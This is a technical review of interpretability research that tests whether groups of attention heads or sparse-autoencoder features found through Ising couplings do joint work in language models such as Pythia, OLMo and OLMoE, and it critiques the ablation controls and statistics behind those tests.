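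Goodfire has moved on to autoencoders that learn groups from the start. The models in *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers* (Fel, Kowal and Byun) switch whole blocks of directions on or off together, so researchers don't have to fit couplings afterwards. In an artificial test, they recovered the known shapes much better than a standard SAE did. The accompanying paper, *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), finds that visual concepts typically have two to four dimensions. Both papers cover vision and image models. Training such a model on Llama's activations would independently check the Ising groups, including the one for epistemic uncertainty.

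As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a replication of the Llama groups. A replication should use a second autoencoder as well as new text, because features vary between training runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared nine autoencoders that differed only in their random starting point, and about 35% of the features in one had no counterpart in any of the others. Bhalla and colleagues likewise found little agreement between the individual features of different autoencoders, but strong agreement in how they represented positions along the same known manifold. If the Ising groups reflect the language model rather than one particular autoencoder, a second autoencoder should produce groups that trace the same scales, even if the features in them differ.

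## Do attention heads grouped by their couplings do joint work in the model?

Bhalla and colleagues judged their groups of features by whether each group traced a continuous concept. Xu tests groups of attention heads more strictly, by removing each group, rerunning the model, and comparing the damage with that from removing random heads. Four groups passed, all in two ordinary transformers. The fifth, in a mixture-of-experts model, failed because the model's predictions improved without it. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, use ablation similarly on groups of sparse-autoencoder features, but as of December 2026 Xu's appears to be the only such test of groups found with Ising couplings.

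### From attention weights to groups

Xu studied Pythia 1B, which has 128 heads, and OLMo 1B and OLMoE-1B-7B, which have 256 each. The inputs were 2,000 examples of natural text and 2,000 synthetic sequences. In each synthetic sequence, a random token A is followed by a random token B, and A returns at the end, so a model that can copy from context should predict B. For each head, Xu took the largest attention weight at the position of the prediction and recorded whether it was above or below that head's median.

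The median split hides how much each head varies. A head whose largest weight ranges from 0.1 to 0.9 and a head that stays between 0.97 and 0.99 are each on in half the examples. Many heads in these models are also attention sinks, which give the first token far more than an even share of attention regardless of the text. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) counted 207 sinks among OLMo's 256 heads. For a sink, being on probably just means attending to the first token a little more than usual.

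Xu fits the couplings by pseudolikelihood with an L2 penalty that has almost no effect, about $10^{-6}\sum_jJ_{ij}^2$ when the log-likelihood is averaged over 2,000 examples. Xu then discards the signs of the couplings and applies spectral clustering, which uses the main eigenvectors of a rescaled coupling matrix to turn each head into a point, then groups nearby points.

Spectral clustering requires the number of groups in advance. Xu tried five numbers from 4 to 12 and kept the one whose groups best matched existing labels for the heads. The labels come from *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) and describe where a head attends, for example to the first token or the previous one. The adjusted Rand index, which measures the agreement, is 1 for identical groupings and averages 0 for random ones. The best value was 0.35, for Pythia on natural text, and the other fits to the two ordinary models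 reached about 0.2.

Xu also used the labels to choose which group to ablate. Xu multiplied three scores: the share of a group's labelled heads that have the same label, the strength of its inner couplings relative to its outer ones, and its size up to a limit. The couplings do not depend on the labels, but the choice of group favours heads with sharp, familiar attention patterns, which may be more likely to matter. The test is not circular, because Xu did not use ablation results to choose the group. Still, the four passes are only for the highest-scoring group in each case, and Xu did not ablate the others.

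### The five ablation tests

Xu ablates a head by setting its output to zero before the layer mixes the outputs of all its heads. Huang (2026) shows in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* that zeroing before the mixing matters. In GPT-2 small, zeroing the corresponding slice after the mixing gave effects whose correlation with the correct ones was only 0.057.

Xu reports the loss, the accuracy and the correct token's logit. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct token, so higher is worse. Accuracy is how often the model gives the correct token the highest probability. The logit is the token's raw score, before the model converts scores into probabilities. Each z-score is the group's effect minus the mean effect of five random head sets of the same size, divided by the standard deviation of those five effects.

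| Model and text | Heads removed | Change in loss | Same for controls | Accuracy | Correct token's logit | z (loss, accuracy, logit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, synthetic | 5, in layer 0 | +1.85 | +0.60 ± 0.69 | 1.0% → 0.25% | 2.56 → 0.99 | 1.8, −2.0, −2.7 |
| Pythia, synthetic | 25, in 7 layers | +2.69 | +1.47 ± 0.60 | not reported | 1.81 → 1.17 | 2.1, −1.2, −2.1 |
| OLMo, natural | 10, in layers 0–1 | +1.44 | −0.12 ± 0.04 | 27.8% → 10.4% | 11.44 → 6.56 | 36.4, −50.6, −50.9 |
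| Pythia, natural | 9, in layers 0–3 | +0.05 | −0.24 ± 0.15 | 27.9% → 21.1% | 12.19 → 9.19 | 2.0, −9.9, −52.5 |
| OLMoE, natural (637 examples) | 22, in 8 layers | −0.65 | −0.08 ± 0.11 | down 1.7 points | down 1.52 | −5.6, −0.2, −3.0 |

The OLMo result on natural text is the strongest. Without the ten heads, the model got 208 of the 2,000 examples right instead of 556. Removing any one of the five control sets instead slightly reduced the loss.

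The synthetic tests are much weaker evidence, because the models can barely do the task. OLMo was right in 20 of 2,000 examples before the ablation and in 5 after it. Its loss before the ablation was 9.47, worse than the 9.20 it would get by guessing evenly among the 9,900 tokens that B could be. The couplings also did not identify the heads that do the copying. According to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, removing just two heads, in layers 2 and 4, cuts OLMo's accuracy on this task from 1% to 0.05%. Xu ablated a group of five heads in layer 0, all labelled as attending to the current token.

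Removing all 16 heads in layer 0 raised the loss by 1.78, and removing only these five raised it slightly more. Xu infers that the other 11 heads contribute almost nothing or duplicate the five. But removing random sets of five heads from the same layer raised the loss by 0.60 on average, so some of the others probably do contribute.

### Five controls are too few

A standard deviation computed from five numbers is very imprecise. If the control effects follow a normal distribution, the true value could easily be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. OLMo's z-score of 36 could then easily be 13 or 61, and scores as close as 50.9 and 52.5 can't be meaningfully ranked.

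The imprecision matters more for small z-scores. With five controls, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs a z-score of about 2.3, not the usual 1.6. Of the six z-scores in the synthetic tests, only the $-2.7$ for OLMo's logit passes. A test based on ranks does not assume a normal distribution. Huang drew 1,000 controls and used the p-value $(k+1)/(n+1)$, where $n$ is the number of controls and $k$ is how many of them match or beat the group. With five controls, this p-value cannot be lower than 1/6.

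Xu had already found that random-ablation controls can be unstable. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* reports eight random ablations in the same layers of Pythia 1B, on the synthetic task. Accuracy ranged from 0.65% to 28.3%, compared with 4.05% for the intact model. The same check on OLMo gave a much narrower range, 0.75% to 1.95%.

In Pythia's synthetic test, the five controls differed little from one another. The seven layers contain 56 heads, and 25 of them are in the group. If the controls exclude the group, as the protocol requires, each control consists of 25 of the remaining 31 heads, so any two controls share at least 19.

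### Early heads against late ones

For the synthetic tests, Xu drew the controls from the same layers as the group. For natural text, the protocol describes the controls only as random heads from outside the group, so they were apparently not matched by layer. This is a serious weakness in the OLMo test, because all ten heads in the group are in the first two layers. Ten random heads from the other 246 would include, on average, about eight attention sinks and fewer than one head from those layers.

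The test therefore compares ten early heads with ten mostly later ones, and early heads may matter more regardless of their couplings. The review *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes how removing early heads causes failures in later heads that depend on them, while removing late heads has more local effects. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* itself recommends matching heads by layer, because some layers contribute more to the final scores than others.

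The choice of controls could greatly change the result. Random sets of heads from OLMo's first layer raised the loss on synthetic text by 0.60, with a standard deviation of 0.69. If layer-matched controls behaved like that on natural text, the effect of the ten-head group would be only 1.2 standard deviations above their mean. This is only an illustration, because the text and the number of heads differ. Layer matching made little difference in Huang's test on GPT-2 small, though, where the five selected heads had an effect of 0.41 nats, against an average of 0.03 for random heads and 0.05 for heads matched by layer.

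The missing control, a comparison with other heads from the same layers, would be easy to run. The group has four heads in layer 0 and six in layer 1, and the remaining heads in those layers can form 103,950 sets with the same split. Testing a thousand of these sets would show whether the group is special beyond being in early layers.

### A falling logit with an unchanged loss

In Pythia on natural text, the correct token's logit fell by 3.0 but the loss rose by only 0.05. Xu attributes the difference to redundancy: the group does specific work, and later layers partly reconstruct its contribution. But the definition of the loss suggests a simpler explanation. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

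$$\text{loss}=\ln\sum_v e^{z_v}-z_{\text{correct}}.$$

Adding the same number to every logit does not change the probabilities or the loss. Since the correct token's logit fell by 3.00 and the loss rose by 0.05, the first term must have fallen by 2.95. Nearly all of the drop was therefore a shift that the correct token shared with its main competitors, and such a shift does not affect the prediction. The z-score of $-52.5$ mostly measures this shift.

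The group of heads in Pythia still seems to matter. Removing it lowered accuracy by 6.8 percentage points, and the loss was 0.29 higher than after removing random heads. These results are better reasons than the logit to count the test as a pass.

Xu nevertheless recommends the logit as the main indicator, ahead of accuracy and loss. Following this recommendation would undermine the paper's own counterexample. Xu's criteria count a falling logit as damage, and the correct token's logit fell by 1.52 on the OLMoE examples for which the group was found. The z-score of this fall, $-3.0$, is larger in magnitude than OLMo's $-2.7$ on synthetic text, which contributed to a pass. Yet Xu describes the OLMoE fall as an effect in the wrong direction. OLMoE's predictions improved, as the lower loss shows, because the logits of competing tokens fell even more than the correct token's. Subtracting $\ln\sum_v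 e^{z_v}$ from the logit would fix the measure, but the result is just minus the loss.

### The mixture-of-experts counterexample

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has many feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. OLMoE has 64 experts per layer and uses eight for each token. When Xu fitted couplings to all 2,000 natural-text examples, the groups had no relation to the head labels, with an index of 0.006.

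Xu suspected that heads are coupled differently depending on which experts are in use, so Xu sorted the examples into four subsets by their routing and fitted each one separately. One subset, with 637 examples, had an index of 0.19. Xu also divided the same examples randomly into four subsets ten times. The highest index from each random division averaged 0.085, with a standard deviation of 0.035, so 0.19 was 3 standard deviations above the random average.

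This comparison is not quite fair, because the random subsets had only about 500 examples each. With 255 predictors, they had slightly under two examples per predictor, few enough to make separation likely, while the largest routing subset, with 637 examples, had 2.5. Agreement with the labels was also higher in the larger routing subsets: 0.02 and 0.01 with just over 400 examples, 0.08 with 541, and 0.19 with 637. Sample size cannot be the full explanation, since all 2,000 examples together gave almost no agreement. A better null would use random subsets of the same four sizes.

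Xu ablated a group of 22 heads, only two of which had a label. Removing the group lowered the loss by 0.65 on the 637 examples and by 1.25 on the others, where removing random sets of heads lowered it by only 0.20. Xu concludes that the heads mostly add noise that varies with the routing, and that the group is not a circuit (a set of components that the model relies on for some function).

The improvement could also come from the model becoming less confident. On the examples outside the subset, the intact model's average loss was 7.65, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of about one in 2,100. A model that is often confidently wrong can lower its loss just by becoming less confident. This would hardly change its accuracy, which fell by only 1.7 points inside the subset and rose by only 1.2 outside. Comparing how spread out the predictions are before and after the ablation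 would test this explanation.

An improvement also does not prove that the heads do no joint work. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes heads that suppress particular predictions, and cases where removing heads improves performance. A group of such heads could cooperate closely and still fail Xu's test. The counterexample does show that a group can look statistically real without helping the model on the text where it was found.

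Xu's ablation method may also have contributed. Setting a head's output to zero puts the network in a state that did not occur in training. Xu acknowledges that the contrast between OLMoE and the other models could reverse with a less disruptive method, such as replacing the output with its average.

### Would plain correlations have found the same groups?

Xu mentions that clustering the heads by mutual information matched the labels about twice as well as the Ising fit did in both ordinary models. For two heads that are each on in half the examples, the mutual information depends only on their correlation $c$:

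$$I=\tfrac12\big[(1+c)\ln(1+c)+(1-c)\ln(1-c)\big].$$

It increases with the size of $c$, so it ranks the pairs in the same order as the size of the plain correlation. Conditioning each pair on all the other heads therefore made the groups worse by the paper's measure.

Xu suggests that the median split is responsible. Bhalla and colleagues needed the Ising model partly to deal with features that are nearly always on, and the split leaves no such heads. Noise is another likely cause, since a correlation involves only two heads, while a coupling depends on a regression with 255 predictors. Heads with the same label may instead respond to the same thing in the text, in which case conditioning on the other heads removes the dependence that would have grouped them.

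Plain correlations would very probably have found OLMo's five heads in layer 0. The ten couplings among these heads were all positive and averaged 0.336. Taken on their own, five heads with that coupling have a pairwise correlation of 0.68, or 0.27 if Xu's figures are regression coefficients that still need halving. Both values are far above the sampling error of about 0.02. It is unclear whether this is also true of the other groups, because Xu did not ablate the groups found with mutual information.

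### Why groups may survive inflated couplings

The individual inferred couplings are probably too large. Kloucek and colleagues fitted a curve to their benchmark that, when scaled to 256 heads and 2,000 examples, implies that the spread of inferred couplings is at least 1.6 times the true spread, if the heads are as densely coupled as the benchmark's units. The factor is about 1.25 for Pythia's 128 heads and about 3.4 for the 637 OLMoE examples.

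Much of this inflation need not affect the groups. Logistic regression theory predicts that part of it multiplies all the couplings by a common factor, and spectral clustering gives the same groups if every coupling doubles. Abbara and colleagues found that pseudolikelihood can identify which couplings exist while overestimating their size, at least in large sparse networks.

Random error is more of a problem because Xu discards the signs, so errors in either direction look like couplings and do not cancel. If no heads were coupled, the fit for OLMo would still give couplings with an average size of about 0.02, or 0.04 before halving. On synthetic text, the average size outside the five-head group was 0.058, a good part of which could be noise. The average inside the group was almost six times as large and was taken over ten pairs, so one of those couplings could be badly wrong and the heads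 would still be grouped together.

Modest errors could more easily move heads in or out of looser groups, such as Pythia's 25-head group, where the inner couplings were only 1.45 times as strong as the outer ones. Xu also found that the groups from synthetic and natural text hardly agreed within the same model, with an agreement index between 0.00 and 0.15. Some of the disagreement must come from the difference in text, but some may be noise. Fitting two halves of one batch separately and comparing the groups would show how much is noise.

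### Attention patterns during training

Xu also used saved checkpoints to study when heads become important to the model during training, and whether this shows in their attention patterns. After 2 billion tokens of training, the OLMo heads that would later become sinks gave the first token only 0.6 times an even share of attention, far below the 30 times required to count as a sink. Yet removing them reduced accuracy by 6.1 standard deviations more than removing random heads did. This comparison is hard to interpret because, if Xu removed all 207 eventual sinks, only 49 other heads were left, too few for a control set of equal size.

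In Pythia, by contrast, removing the previous-token heads after 1 billion tokens of training lowered the loss and left accuracy about the same. Yet these heads gave the previous token 74 times the attention it would get if attention were spread evenly. Their outputs also varied in many directions, which Xu had treated as another sign of specialised work.

One possible explanation is that Pythia's induction heads, which use information from previous-token heads for copying, had not formed by then. In the fully trained model, removing eight previous-token heads cut accuracy on the copying task from 4.05% to zero. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam and colleagues similarly found that a head's role in Llama 3 models depends on its interactions with other heads.

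### Joint work, or several useful heads

Even with a perfect control, a group could pass Xu's test either because its heads work together or because it contains one or two heads that are important on their own. Telling these cases apart requires also removing the heads one at a time, which Xu did not do for the coupled groups.

*Spectral Probe-Circuits* gives an example of heads doing joint work. In a small model trained to retrieve a code word, removing each of four heads on its own reduced accuracy by 1, 4, 7 and 25 percentage points, which sum to 37. Removing all four together reduced it by 69 points. The heads evidently compensate for one another, so removing one does less harm while the others remain.

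*The Communication Map of a Transformer* reports a similar pattern for a group of 30 heads in GPT-2 small, found from the weights alone. Fixing the outputs of all 30 heads at their averages removed 94.7% of the model's ability to copy from context. The median for five random sets with the same number of heads in each layer was 1.9%. The five known induction heads in the group accounted for 60.8%, although most of the other 25 had almost no effect individually. The author chose this group because it contained the induction heads, so the result does not show that every group in the map has a function.

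For OLMo's ten heads on natural text, the same check would take ten single ablations and 45 double ones. The effect of removing heads $i$ and $j$ together, minus the sum of their separate effects, measures how much each head's importance depends on the other. Comparing these 45 differences with the fitted couplings $J_{ij}$ would test each coupling individually.
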